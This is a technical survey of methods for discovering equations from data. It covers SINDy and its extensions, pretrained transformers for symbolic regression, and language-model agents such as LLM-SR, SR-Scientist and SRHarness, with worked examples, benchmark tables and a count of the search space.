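Even with perfect data, SINDy depends on two assumptions stated in *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018): the user has measured the variables that drive the system, and the library contains the terms of the true equation.

The choice of variables matters. A pendulum, for example, passes through the same angle in both directions, so no function of the angle alone can give its rate of change. The program also needs the velocity. Adding more terms doesn't make up for a missing variable. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) hid one of the three variables in a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, and SINDy could not reproduce the oscillations even with terms up to the eighth order.

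When a fluid flows past a cylinder above a certain speed, its wake starts to oscillate. The oscillation seemed to follow an equation with cubic terms, although the underlying equations of fluid flow have only quadratic ones. Researchers took about 15 years to find the explanation, which involves a third variable, z, for how far the average flow has shifted. Once the oscillation has settled, z is nearly equal to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz looks like the cubic x(x² + y²). SINDy found the quadratic equations when Brunton and colleagues gave it data that included the approach to the settled state, but returned the cubic ones when they left those data out.

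They present this as a discovery that had taken experts nearly 30 years, counting from the early theory. That seems to give the program too much credit, because they took the variable z from the work that had resolved the puzzle. Finding the equations was still an achievement, but choosing z was probably harder.

A missing term can be as misleading as a missing variable. If the logistic library contains only 1 and x, the best fit is dx/dt = 0.17, which is easy to read but wrong. The user would see from the large errors that something is wrong. The problem is harder to notice when other terms can approximate the missing one. For example, a polynomial can replace the sine in a pendulum's equation over moderate swings, but it fails for larger ones.

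Using a very large library to solve this creates other problems. *AutoSINDy* (2026) describes a run with noisy data in which a library of 50 terms produced an equation with 92 operators for a simple oscillator that needs only three operators. *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning* (2026) found that wrongly chosen terms tend to be strongly correlated with the true terms they replace. AutoSINDy therefore builds its library automatically, combining sparse regression with genetic programming.

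Ratios need special treatment because SINDy can only add terms together. An enzyme reaction might follow dx/dt = 0.6 − 1.5x/(0.3 + x), where x is the concentration of the substance that the enzyme breaks down. The 0.3 is inside the fraction, so linear regression can't fit it. Multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x and rearranging gives

x(dx/dt) = 0.18 − 0.9x − 0.3(dx/dt)

which is a sum of simple terms again. The difficulty is that the program doesn't know which term to put on the left. If it puts everything on one side and asks for a total of zero, setting all the coefficients to zero is a perfect but useless answer. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, try each candidate on the left in turn. A term from the true equation gives a short, accurate fit, and a wrong one usually gives a long, inaccurate fit. On this enzyme equation, their method tolerated over 100,000 times as much noise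 as an earlier one for ratios. It also recovered the equations of a double pendulum at low noise, but only after they had used their knowledge of mechanics to shorten the library.

### Are learned coordinates legible?

Sometimes nobody knows which variables to use. A pendulum has a short equation in terms of its angle, but a video of it consists of thousands of pixel values. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (Champion, Lusch and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The researchers train it jointly with SINDy so that the compressed numbers both retain enough information to reconstruct the input and follow a short equation.

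With simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten training runs found the correct equation. In another test, the Lorenz system was hidden in 128 measured quantities. The program returned equations with seven terms that didn't look like the Lorenz equations, but a change of variables turned them into nearly the same form. The method needed almost noise-free data, although *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) has since added a denoising step.

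The equations are short, but understanding them also requires knowing what their variables mean. In the logistic example, the coordinate z = ln(x/(1 − x)) turns the law into dz/dt = 1, but almost all the content of the law is now in the definition of z. A reader who has that definition as a formula can recover the original law. If the definition is a neural network with thousands of weights, the reader can follow the equation but can't tell what quantity it describes.

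The coordinates can also change from one training run to the next. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) notes that their scale and sign are arbitrary, and that they have no inherent physical meaning without further analysis. Its method, Edwin, ties each coordinate to known features of the data. The result was more favourable in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), where coordinates learned from aerodynamic data varied between runs but their physical organisation stayed highly consistent. Learned coordinates can therefore reveal how many variables matter and how these interact, but they don't meet this report's standard of legibility until someone connects them to known quantities.

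### When noise is part of the law

So far, noise has meant errors in measurement, but chance can also act on the system itself. A bad winter reduces a population, and the next year's growth starts from the smaller number. A stochastic differential equation includes such shocks:

dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW

The drift, f, is the predictable part of the change. The diffusion, g, scales the random shocks dW. For a population with logistic growth and shocks proportional to its size, f might be x − x² and g 0.1x.

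de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2026), in *Symbolic Discovery of Stochastic Differential Equations with Genetic Programming*, evolve f and g together as a pair of expression trees. Over a short time τ, each pair predicts that the next value will follow a bell curve with mean x + τf(x) and standard deviation √τ·g(x). The score is the probability that the pair gives to the values that actually came next. If g is too small, the observed jumps become very improbable. If it is too large, the prediction is spread over values that rarely occur.

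Earlier methods, which used sparse regression, sorted the data into bins, estimated the average change and its spread in each bin, and then fitted f and g separately. This becomes impractical with many variables, since dividing each of ten variables into four intervals gives more than a million bins. The genetic program handled such systems much better, though it didn't always find the exact equations. In a noisy version of the chaotic, three-variable Rössler system, one of the true diffusion terms was 0.1x. The genetic program's best run gave 0.083x, while sparse regression gave a constant, 0.306.

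Sparse regression did better than the genetic program on some simpler problems. For an oscillator with two variables, it found the correct form of the diffusion, which the genetic program never did. Modelling the noise often improved the estimate of the drift. When the noise depended on x in a complicated way, a version of the genetic program that fitted only the drift did consistently worse than the one that also modelled the noise.

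All of these tests used simulated systems with every variable measured exactly, and for the ordinary equations the program needed only addition and multiplication. Even so, de Vries and colleagues sometimes got accurate fits from partly incorrect equations, because the drift can account for some of the randomness and the diffusion for some of the predictable change. With real data, the program would also have to separate the shocks from measurement error, which they expect to be even harder.

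## Transformers trained to write an equation from a dataset

Genetic programming and exhaustive search start from scratch on every dataset, so solving earlier problems doesn't make them faster on later ones. In *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) moved most of the computation into a one-time training phase. They trained a transformer on millions of invented equations, each paired with data calculated from it. Given a new dataset, the trained network can propose equations within seconds.

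### Training on invented equations

The training examples are cheap because a computer can generate as many as it needs. The program, NeSymReS, makes each one in four steps:

1. It takes a random expression tree with up to three variables from a collection of 10 million, all simplified algebraically in advance.
2. It inserts up to three random constants between 1 and 5.
3. It picks a random range for each variable, somewhere between −10 and 10, and draws points from it.
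4. It calculates the formula's value at every point.

The network receives the points and has to output the formula as a sequence of symbols, with each operator placed before its inputs so that no brackets are necessary. Kepler's law, T = a√a, becomes the sequence mul, a, sqrt, a. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the points into a compact summary that doesn't depend on their order. The other half, the decoder, outputs one symbol at a time. At each step it gives every possible symbol a probability, based on the data D and the symbols already written. Training adjusts the network to reduce

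L = −Σ log P(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, D)

where sₖ is the k-th symbol of the true formula. If the four symbols of Kepler's law got probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole formula would have a probability of 0.18 and L would be 1.7. This quantity rewards the right symbols, not a good fit. A wrong formula that fits almost perfectly earns nothing for its fit.

NeSymReS writes a skeleton, which is a formula with placeholders for the constants. For example, the skeleton of 4.2 sin(0.3x₁) + x₂ is ◇ sin(◇x₁) + x₂. For a new dataset, it uses beam search, keeping the 32 most probable partial sequences as it writes. It then fits the constants of each finished skeleton with BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, and returns the formula with the lowest error.

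Training took three days on one graphics card and covered about 225 million equations, counting different constants separately. On 52 equations from the *Feynman Lectures*, NeSymReS matched the best accuracy of gplearn, a genetic programming package, in less than a thousandth of the time. All 52 skeletons were in its training collection, though with other constants and data points, so Biggio and colleagues also tested 200 equations that were not in the collection. NeSymReS still outperformed the other methods at most time limits. They counted an equation as correct if at least 95 percent of its predictions were within about 5 percent of the true values, a standard that a formula of the wrong form can meet.

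### Predicting the constants as well

Even with the right skeleton, an optimiser can settle on the wrong constants. *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) introduced E2E, a network trained to output the constants too. It represents each number by three tokens: a sign, up to four digits and a power of ten. Jupiter's distance from the Sun, 5.203 AU, becomes +, 5203, E-3. The BFGS optimiser then starts from the predicted constants instead of random ones.

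The table shows their example, whose true formula is sin(10x)exp(0.1y). It also shows the share of random test formulas that each method predicted to within 0.1 percent, ignoring the worst 5 percent of points.

| Method | Formula returned | Share within 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a skeleton, then fit constants | −sin(1.7x)(0.059y + 0.19) | 17% |
| Predict everything, no fitting | sin(9.9x)exp(0.1y) | 9% |
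| Predict everything, refit from random constants | −sin(0.095x)exp(0.27y) | 19% |
| Predict everything, refit from predicted constants | sin(10x)exp(0.1y) | 29% |

E2E accepts up to ten variables and rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it can handle data in any units. Rescaling can complicate simple laws. For the three planets, the rescaled distance is z = (a − 2.197)/2.141, and a√a becomes (2.141z + 2.197)√(2.141z + 2.197). The network must then predict four constants where the original law needed none, and small errors in them leave extra terms when the program converts z back to a.

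### Differential equations from a single trajectory

d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *ODEFormer*, applied the same idea to equations of change. They generated random systems of up to six differential equations, solved each one numerically from a random starting point, and trained a transformer to output the system from that one solution. They threw out solutions that grew too large and most of those that quickly settled down. They also added up to 10 percent noise and removed up to half the points.

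Unlike SINDy, ODEFormer doesn't need estimates of the derivatives or a list of candidate terms. But its training equations contain only sums, products, sines, squares and reciprocals, so it can't write a logarithm.

The test set, ODEBench, has 63 known systems with one to four variables. A prediction counted as accurate if its R² was above 0.9, where 1 means a perfect match to the true curve. PySR was occasionally better on very clean data, but ODEFormer's lead grew as noise increased and points went missing. ODEFormer took seconds, while every other method except SINDy took minutes. However, when d'Ascoli and colleagues started the systems from a new initial condition, every method's accuracy fell by about half. Many of the equations had fitted one curve without capturing the law behind it. ODEFormer also struggled with chaotic systems, and it requires measurements of every variable. Its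 designers recommend it mainly for generating hypotheses.

*Al-Khwarizmi* (2025) gives general-purpose models plots and descriptions of a system. It reports finding 60 percent more equations with an R² above 0.99 than ODEFormer on two benchmarks. For partial differential equations, *FoundPDE* identifies the right type of equation 97.5 percent of the time, but only among types it was trained on. It recovered some equations that combine two types, but whether it can do so systematically is still open.

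### Planning while writing

A decoder that only picks probable symbols never checks whether the formula it is writing fits the data. *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (2023) adds this check with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used by programs that play chess and Go. At each step, TPSR takes a few of the most probable next symbols and has the transformer complete a formula from each. It scores these formulas on fit and simplicity, then uses the scores to decide which symbols to explore further. This brings back some of the search that pretraining was meant to avoid, but the transformer narrows it to a few options per step.

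### How much faster, and at what cost

Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* that transformers are about 200 to 1,000 times faster than search, but those figures match a comparison of their smallest network with the slowest search program. Their largest network took 1.58 seconds per Feynman equation on an ordinary processor and 0.32 seconds on a graphics card, while PySR took 3.82 seconds. The time saved is useful to someone with thousands of datasets but hardly matters to a scientist with one.

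The main experiment used 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, with 255 data points for each. The points came from the range used in a network's training, from a smaller part of that range, or from entirely outside it. A formula counted as recovered if it differed from the true one only by an added or multiplied constant. *SymFormer* (2022) is another network that predicts constants together with symbols.

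| Program | Training range | Smaller part of it | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| SymFormer | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TPSR, using E2E | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| PySR | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Polynomial regression | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The first column slightly understates NeSymReS's performance, because many of the formulas have more variables than it can accept. It recovered 62 percent of those with three variables, but only 8 percent outside the training range, so the sharp drop is not an artefact of the test set. The earlier speed comparison with gplearn also looks less impressive, since gplearn recovered only 9 percent of the formulas here.

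E2E's recovery rate was zero even though its predictions were the most accurate of any pure transformer's. For the force on a charge, F = qE, it returned 0.998qE from data in its training range but 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E from data outside it. The second formula is nearly right close to the data, but it doesn't count as recovery. E2E's formulas were also long, with about 20 operators on average, and very flexible. Voigt and colleagues took E2E's formula for one two-variable problem and refitted only its 12 constants to the other problems in a set of 14. The average R² was 0.989. A cubic polynomial with ten constants did slightly better, at 0.996, so E2E's accuracy probably came more from the flexibility of its formulas than from finding the law.

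Voigt and colleagues trained their own network with and without rescaling the data. Without rescaling, recovery fell from 35 percent inside the training range to 9 percent outside. With it, recovery was 23 percent in both cases, still well below PySR's 40 percent. Because rescaling removed the drop, these results are more encouraging than the paper's argument that it wouldn't solve the problem.

The choice of training formulas mattered even more. Recovery inside the range fell from 35 to 3 percent when randomly generated trees replaced a systematic list of short, distinct formulas. NeSymReS also trains on random trees and does much better, probably because it simplifies them first. *ERBench* (2026) recommends that benchmarks draw on many domains to test pretrained programs on data unlike their training data.

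### Do the networks copy their training formulas?

A network can also fail on data from a familiar range if the formula is new. In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Sato and Sato (2025) trained NeSymReS on 100,000 formulas and tested it on 150 whose expression trees were not among them. Over 97 percent of the trees it produced were copies from the training set, and all of these were wrong because no test formula had a tree from that set. The setting was artificial, with few operators and a hundredth as many training formulas as the original NeSymReS. They then trained a similar network on 1.5 million formulas with a fuller set of operators. Fewer than 12 percent of its outputs were new, and by that point adding more training formulas helped little.

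Voigt and colleagues found a milder version of this. About 51 percent of the Feynman equations were in their network's training set, but these made up 82.6 percent of the ones it recovered, so the network was about four and a half times as likely to recover an equation from the training set as one outside it. They attribute most of the successes to memorisation, but in another of their tests, on random formulas of the same kind, the network did almost as well on formulas held back from training (13 percent recovered) as on those in the training set (15 percent).

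That small gap suggests that whether an equation was in the training set matters little in itself. The set consisted of short formulas, so the Feynman equations missing from it were probably longer and harder to recover anyway.

Sato and Sato also proved a limit on transformers' ability to choose the last variable of an otherwise complete formula. Choosing the best variable requires evaluating the whole nested formula on the data, but a transformer performs only a fixed number of steps before it outputs each symbol. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can make this choice correctly for formulas of every length. The theorem doesn't give the length at which failures begin, so it may not explain the copying of short formulas.

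Extra computation while the network writes a formula helped in different ways. TPSR's planning produced many more new formulas, but they fitted the data less well. Widening the beam search from 5 to 150 candidates improved the fit, although most outputs were still copies. Sato and Sato improved both novelty and fit by repeatedly giving the network pieces of its own best formulas as hints.

### SymbolicLM and its 57.98 percent

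The networks above trained only on numbers and formulas. *A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics* (2025) added hints such as physical units and likely operators. *SymbolicLM* (September 2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model. Its training set, PhysSymbArena, contains 160,000 random formulas with data. A program labels their variables with physical quantities and keeps only labels for which the units balance, but the formulas are not laws of nature.

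Training and use have three stages. The percentages are the share of PhysSymbArena test formulas for which the largest error was within a set tolerance. Qwen3-8B scored 1.2 percent before the first stage, and PySR scored 50.6 percent.

1. The model practises writing the formula from a prompt that lists the data points, names and units (43.8 percent).
2. In reinforcement learning, it writes eight candidates per problem. A candidate earns nothing if it is not a valid formula or its units don't balance. Otherwise its reward depends on its fit and its similarity to the true formula (46.5 percent).
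3. On a new dataset, the program keeps the five best candidates and asks the model to modify or recombine them, while BFGS fits the constants (55.1 percent).

The 57.98 percent figure comes from a different test, in which the model found the right skeleton for 69 of 119 Feynman equations. The scoring replaces all constants except exponents with a placeholder and checks whether the predicted and true formulas match. For Coulomb's law, kq₁q₂/r² would count as correct even with the wrong value of k, but kq₁q₂/r³ would not. The score can't be compared directly with PySR's 45 percent in the table above, which came from a different set of formulas and a stricter rule about constants.

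When the paper compares SymbolicLM directly with PySR on the Feynman equations, it uses the error tolerance instead. SymbolicLM scored 64.7 percent and PySR 63.9 percent, a difference of one equation. SymbolicLM's lead was larger, 41.4 to 34.2 percent, on a benchmark of known equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms.

Some of the Feynman successes may also come from memory. Many of these equations are short enough for a random generator to produce, as the NeSymReS collection showed, and Qwen3-8B had probably seen the famous ones in ordinary text. Names and units in a prompt could help it recall a law rather than infer it from the data. Removing them made little difference on PhysSymbArena (43.0 percent against 43.8), but the labels there are randomly assigned, so they give a model no known law to recall. Removing names and units from the Feynman problems would be more informative.

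## Language models that propose and revise equations

SymbolicLM is a general language model with special training in symbolic regression. Most of the systems in this section instead use a model without additional training and prompt it repeatedly. The model proposes an equation, ordinary software fits the constants and measures the error, and the best results go into the next prompt.

### LLM-SR on a damped spring

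Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, describe an early system of this kind, which repeats five steps:

1. The program assembles a prompt. It describes the problem and the variables in words, includes the code that will score the answers, and shows two earlier equations as examples. The first prompt has a simple linear equation instead.
2. The language model writes four new equations, each as a short Python function with placeholders for the constants.
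3. The program runs each function and throws out any that crash or take more than 30 seconds. A numerical optimiser such as BFGS fits the constants.
4. If an equation has a lower mean squared error than any other in its group, the program stores it there. The groups develop separately, like PySR's populations, which helps to keep the search varied. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which reran LLM-SR for comparison, used ten groups.
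5. For the next prompt, the program picks a group at random and draws two examples from it, favouring low error and short code.

Take a weight on a spring, with friction that grows as the cube of its speed. The true law is dv/dt = −2x − 0.5v³, where x is the position and v the velocity. Suppose that we know dv/dt exactly at 16 points, which are all the combinations of −2, −1, 1 and 2 for x and v. The first prompt might contain this function:

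```
def equation(x, v, params):
    restoring_force = params[0] * x
    damping_force = params[1] * v
    return restoring_force + damping_force
```

The table shows two of the four proposals from each of two rounds of the search. The proposals are invented, but the fits are calculated from the 16 points. The speed, s, is the absolute value of v.

| Stage | Proposed form of dv/dt | After fitting | Mean squared error |
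|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p₀x + p₁v | −2x − 1.7v | 0.90 |
| Round 1 | p₀x³ + p₁v | −0.52x³ − 1.7v | 2.01 |
| Round 1 | p₀x + p₁sv | −2x − 0.97sv | 0.12 |
| Round 2 | p₀x + p₁v³ | −2x − 0.5v³ | 0 |
| Round 2 | p₀x + p₁v + p₂sv | −2x + v − 1.5sv | 0 |

In the first round, the model tries a different spring and then a different kind of friction. The new spring makes the fit worse, so the program drops it. Friction that grows as the square of the speed greatly improves the fit. That equation appears in the second prompt beside the original. The comparison suggests trying friction that rises even faster, and the model writes the cubic term.

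The last equation also fits perfectly, because the data contain only two speeds. But it makes no physical sense, since below a speed of about 0.67 its friction would push the weight along instead of slowing it. LLM-SR scores equations on error alone, so it can't distinguish this one from the true law. A measurement at a speed of 3 would separate them, because the true friction there is 13.5 and the false equation gives 10.5. Without that measurement, the main protection is that a language model trained on many examples of friction opposing motion may be less likely to propose the false equation.

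Shojaee and colleagues tested LLM-SR on harder oscillators, which they designed to differ from textbook ones. The law of one was

dv/dt = F sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx exp(γx)

where t is time and the other letters apart from x and v are constants. Using GPT-3.5, the full system reached an error of about 0.0000002 on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. Without the repeated refinement, the error was 0.10. When the model had to write the constants itself, the error was 0.38. Removing the description of the problem also made the results considerably worse, while limiting the model to one-line formulas did less harm. These figures come from one problem and a model that is now several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may be different today.

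Writing equations as programs lets a language model name their parts. For both oscillators, LLM-SR organised its equation into a driving force, a damping force and a restoring force. The names make the equation easier to read, but each is also a claim about mechanism that fitting the data doesn't test. In the spring example, v − 1.5sv in the false equation could be labelled "damping force" and the error would still be zero.

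### Knowing a plausible form and recalling a law

The language model's main contribution is knowledge of what equations in a field tend to look like. Biologists, for example, often write the growth rate of bacteria as a product of four factors, which depend on population density, food, temperature and acidity. A language model can write that structure at the first attempt, whereas a genetic program has to search for it among all the other possible expressions. In their bacterial test, Shojaee and colleagues replaced the usual temperature and acidity factors with invented ones, so the model could reproduce the overall structure from prior knowledge but needed the data for the rest. In their tests, LLM-SR generated roughly 10,000 equations over about 2,500 rounds, while the conventional search programs ran for more than two million iterations.

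This knowledge works like the prior of the Bayesian machine scientist, which favours formulas resembling published ones. A language model's prior is harder to inspect because it is in the model's weights rather than in an explicit formula, and it changes with the wording of the prompt.

The same knowledge can also let a language model recall a law instead of discovering it. Given columns labelled "distance from the Sun" and "orbital period", a model can write T = a^1.5 without using the numbers in them. That may be what an astronomer needs, but it doesn't show that the system could find an unknown law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks contain many famous equations, which makes it hard to tell discovery from memorisation. LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman equations within 20 rounds, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of recitation.

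A recalled law can also be wrong for the data at hand. Fitting will expose a large mistake, such as applying Kepler's formula for planets to Jupiter's moon Callisto. Noisy measurements may hide a small one, such as ignoring Jupiter's mass when predicting its orbital period.

Developers can reduce the risk of recall by hiding what the variables mean. This also hides legitimate clues, such as which quantities are forces, so a drop in the score doesn't show how much of the original score came from recall.

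### Agents that examine the data

In LLM-SR, the language model proposes changes based on a description of the problem and a few earlier equations, without analysing the measurements. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) turns the model into an agent that chooses its own next step. One of its two tools runs code the model writes to analyse the data. The other takes an equation with blank constants, fits them with BFGS and returns the error.

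The spring example shows why this might help. If the agent subtracts the first equation, −2x − 1.7v, from the data, it finds an error of +1.2 wherever v is 1 and −0.6 wherever v is 2. The errors don't depend on x, so the spring term is probably right. The linear friction is too strong at low speed and too weak at high speed, so the true friction must rise faster than v. The agent couldn't learn either of these things from the mean squared error of 0.90 alone.

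SR-Scientist works towards a target error for up to 25 steps, then starts again with a fresh prompt containing the best equations so far. If it has met the target, the program sets a stricter one. It can run 40 of these rounds, making about 1,000 calls to the model. Xia and colleagues used 129 problems from *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a benchmark for language-model systems, to test what each part of SR-Scientist contributed. The problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. The table gives the percentage of problems for which predictions were within 1 percent of the true values, ignoring the worst 5 percent of points.

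| Version | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.6 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| No data analysis | 35.7 | 41.1 | 46.5 |
| No memory of earlier equations | 57.4 | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| Random earlier equations instead of the best | 58.1 | 26.4 | 42.0 |

Data analysis helped GPT-OSS-120B a great deal but barely helped GLM-4.5-Air, probably because the models used the tool differently. GPT-OSS-120B often examined the errors left by its equations, as in the spring example, and sometimes worked out constants directly from the data. GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Coder-480B spent about 80 percent of their calls testing equations, and their analysis relied more on summary statistics such as averages and correlations. Memory of earlier equations mattered more for these two models. Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse when shown random earlier equations than when shown none, so a memory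 full of poor equations can hurt performance.

Increasing the number of steps per round helped only up to 25. Xia and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by reinforcement learning on 1,024 invented problems. The reward rose from zero at an average error of 100 percent to its maximum at 0.1 percent, with each tenfold reduction in error adding a third of the maximum. Training raised the model's score from 32.3 to 40.9 percent.

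That reward measures only accuracy, and an accurate equation was usually not the true equation. SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B met the 1 percent standard on 63.6 percent of problems but found the true equation on only 7 percent.

### SRHarness and the software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a language model to its data and tools. It determines which tools the model has, what it sees of earlier work and when a search ends. SRHarness, from Tsinghua University, makes this layer a reusable product that can run with different models and search strategies. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, it has three parts:

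- **Standard tools.** The agent uses the same interface to analyse data, fit constants, run a symbolic search or score an equation, so it doesn't have to write this code each time.
- **A persistent store.** SRHarness keeps each candidate with its error, complexity and origin, and maintains a Pareto front. The store is separate from the conversation, so nothing is lost when the agent starts a new prompt.
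- **Management of long searches.** SRHarness coordinates when a search continues, branches, restarts or stops. It also keeps the best result and can recover from a crash.

The Tsinghua group weakened each part in turn and measured symbolic recovery on physics problems presented without their scientific background or the meanings of the variables.

| Change | Recovery before | Recovery after |
|---|---|---|
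| Only a code executor instead of the full tools | 79.28% | 67.57% |
| Agent sees only the best formula in the store | 74.47% | 66.67% |
| Too many restarts | 74.47% | 66.67% |

All three changes lowered recovery, but none severely. LLM-SRBench has 111 problems of this type, so the first drop amounts to 13 problems and the others to about nine. The article doesn't report the variation between runs or explain why the starting figures differ, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance.

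The tool result is still informative because a code executor can, in principle, do everything the other tools do, since the agent could write its own optimiser or genetic program. The 13 problems therefore measure the benefit of having reliable routines ready to use. This benefit may shrink as models get better at programming, and a general coding agent with a stronger model already comes close to SRHarness.

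SR-Scientist's memory test showed that an agent benefits from seeing its best equations, and the second result suggests that it helps to see several of them. A simpler formula elsewhere on the Pareto front may be a better starting point than the most accurate one.

In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimise the harness automatically. Their confusingly similar system, HarnessSR, can give the language model up to five roles, such as planning a search or diagnosing a failed equation. Five settings control which roles it uses, how many searches run in parallel and how often they repeat, giving 200 possible workflows before any budget limit is applied. HarnessSR tries combinations of workflows and instructions on training problems, then freezes the best one for new data. The underlying model and search program stay the same throughout.

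### Feedback on single terms

An equation's overall error doesn't show which part is at fault. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, which Saveliev, Holt and colleagues presented in May 2026, scores every term separately. Like SINDy, it builds the equation by adding up terms from a library, but a language model, rather than the user, writes the library.

The language model proposes ten terms in the first round and about five in each later round. The program fits their constants by linear regression. It then sets each constant to zero in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and measures the term's influence as the rise in error on held-out data. It keeps the six most influential terms, and the next prompt lists which terms it kept and dropped. A tree search explores several such sequences of revisions in parallel.

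For the spring, suppose the candidate terms are x, v and v³. The fit gives −2x + 0v − 0.5v³, and the terms' influences on the 16 points are 10, 0 and 8.1, so the program can identify the linear term v as useless.

The result is less helpful if the candidates are x, v and sv. The fit is now the false equation −2x + v − 1.5sv, and the influence of v is 2.5. Yet if the program removed v and refitted the other constants, the error would rise by only 0.12, because sv alone can supply most of what v and sv contribute together. Terms that rise and fall together can therefore all look important. Saveliev and colleagues tested for this problem and report that their selection stays reliable when terms are correlated. Even so, influence measures how much an equation depends on a term, so a false term can have high influence in a false equation.

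Saveliev and colleagues also tried letting a second language model choose which of the first model's proposed terms to drop, using its scientific knowledge as well as the scores. By default, the method instead uses a simple numerical rule based on the data, because a language model could invent a reason to delete a useful term. The standard version has to guess any constant inside a term, such as the γ in exp(γx), although a variant can fit these constants. The method also led to a genetics hypothesis that a laboratory experiment later supported.

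### Inferring physical properties first

Physicists often narrow down the form of a law before they look for the law itself. AI Feynman does this with a fixed sequence of tests. *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, February 2026) introduced KeplerAgent, which lets a language model choose which tests to run and how to use the results. The model sets up runs of PySR or PySINDy (a software package for SINDy) and is instructed not to write equations directly.

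One of its tools looks for symmetries in systems of differential equations. It trains a small neural network to predict the rates of change, then searches for transformations that, when applied to the variables, transform the predicted rates in the same way. It returns the answer as a matrix. For two variables, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) means rotating the system doesn't change its law.

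Such a finding can shrink the search dramatically. With two variables and terms up to the third order, SINDy has ten candidate terms for each equation, and so 20 constants to find. If the law has rotational symmetry, it must have the form

dx/dt = ax − by + (x² + y²)(cx − dy)

dy/dt = bx + ay + (x² + y²)(dx + cy)

where a, b, c and d are the only constants left. Noise has far less room to produce false terms, and every equation the program can return will respect the symmetry.

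The agent can give PySR a template that restricts the search to formulas of a certain form. For example, if plots suggest that the effect of x₃ is separate from those of x₁ and x₂, the template can be f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃). The model can also base the template on its memory of similar laws, so this design doesn't remove the risk that it recalls an equation instead of discovering it from the data.

A wrong constraint does more damage than a wrong proposal. LLM-SR can recover from a bad equation in the next round, but a false symmetry or template excludes the true law from the whole run. The symmetry tool learns from a neural network's approximation of the data, so it can make such mistakes when the data are noisy or cover only part of the system's behaviour. The agent can try again with different settings, but only if it recognises that the constraint was at fault. Because the constraint is explicit,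 however, a physicist who knows that the system has no rotational symmetry can reject a constraint that assumes it without examining the equations.

### Auditing the search

机器之心 reports that SRHarness's stored history makes a long search observable, auditable and recoverable. But the results it gives are recovery rates, which don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors when they have the history.

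A reviewer can test a finished equation on new data without knowing how it was found, but the search history is more useful for finding alternatives. In the spring example, if the history included both equations that fit the data perfectly, a reviewer would see that the data are consistent with either one and could compare the two to decide which speed to measure next. A good fit is also less impressive if it is the best of 1,000 attempts.

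The history has to contain the right information. *OpenAI4S* (2026) notes that the harness determines which evidence of the work is kept. LLM-SR stores an equation only if it improves on its group's best, so its store would contain just one of the two perfect equations. The history also has to be short enough to check. A full SR-Scientist run can have 1,000 steps, many with newly written code. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends turning routine operations into tested, versioned tools that researchers can cite. A reviewer could then check a fitting routine once instead of in every run. This is a good argument for SRHarness's standard tools, even if stronger models no longer need them.

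Recording why the model proposed an equation is much harder. The system in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) requires the model to give evidence for each operator it selects and to label its source as "pattern", "memory" or "context". "Memory" seems to mean the results of earlier rounds, which the prompt supplies. No label covers what the model learned in training, so an operator it remembered from a textbook could be recorded as a pattern in the data.

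## Mathematical limits on recovering a law from data

Some limits on equation discovery apply whichever program does the search. For example, two equations fitted the damped spring's 16 points perfectly, so no program could have chosen between them on fit alone. Mathematical results show how hard the search can be, how much noise is enough to hide a law, and when even perfect measurements leave several explanations possible.

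### The number of formulas

Suppose formulas can contain one variable, fitted constants and the four arithmetic operators. A formula with n operators, written as a tree, has n + 1 leaves, each either the variable or a constant. With four choices for each operator and two for each leaf, each tree shape gives 4ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ formulas.

| Operators | Nodes | Tree shapes | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
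| 2 | 5 | 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 5,120 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 114,688 |
| 5 | 11 | 42 | 2,752,512 |

A second variable would multiply the last row by about 11. Many of these formulas are duplicates, but removing them doesn't stop the growth. Using a slightly larger set of operators, Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, counted 80,407 distinct formulas with up to ten nodes, about a fiftieth of the number of trees. With up to 12 nodes, they counted 1,083,803, about 13 times as many.

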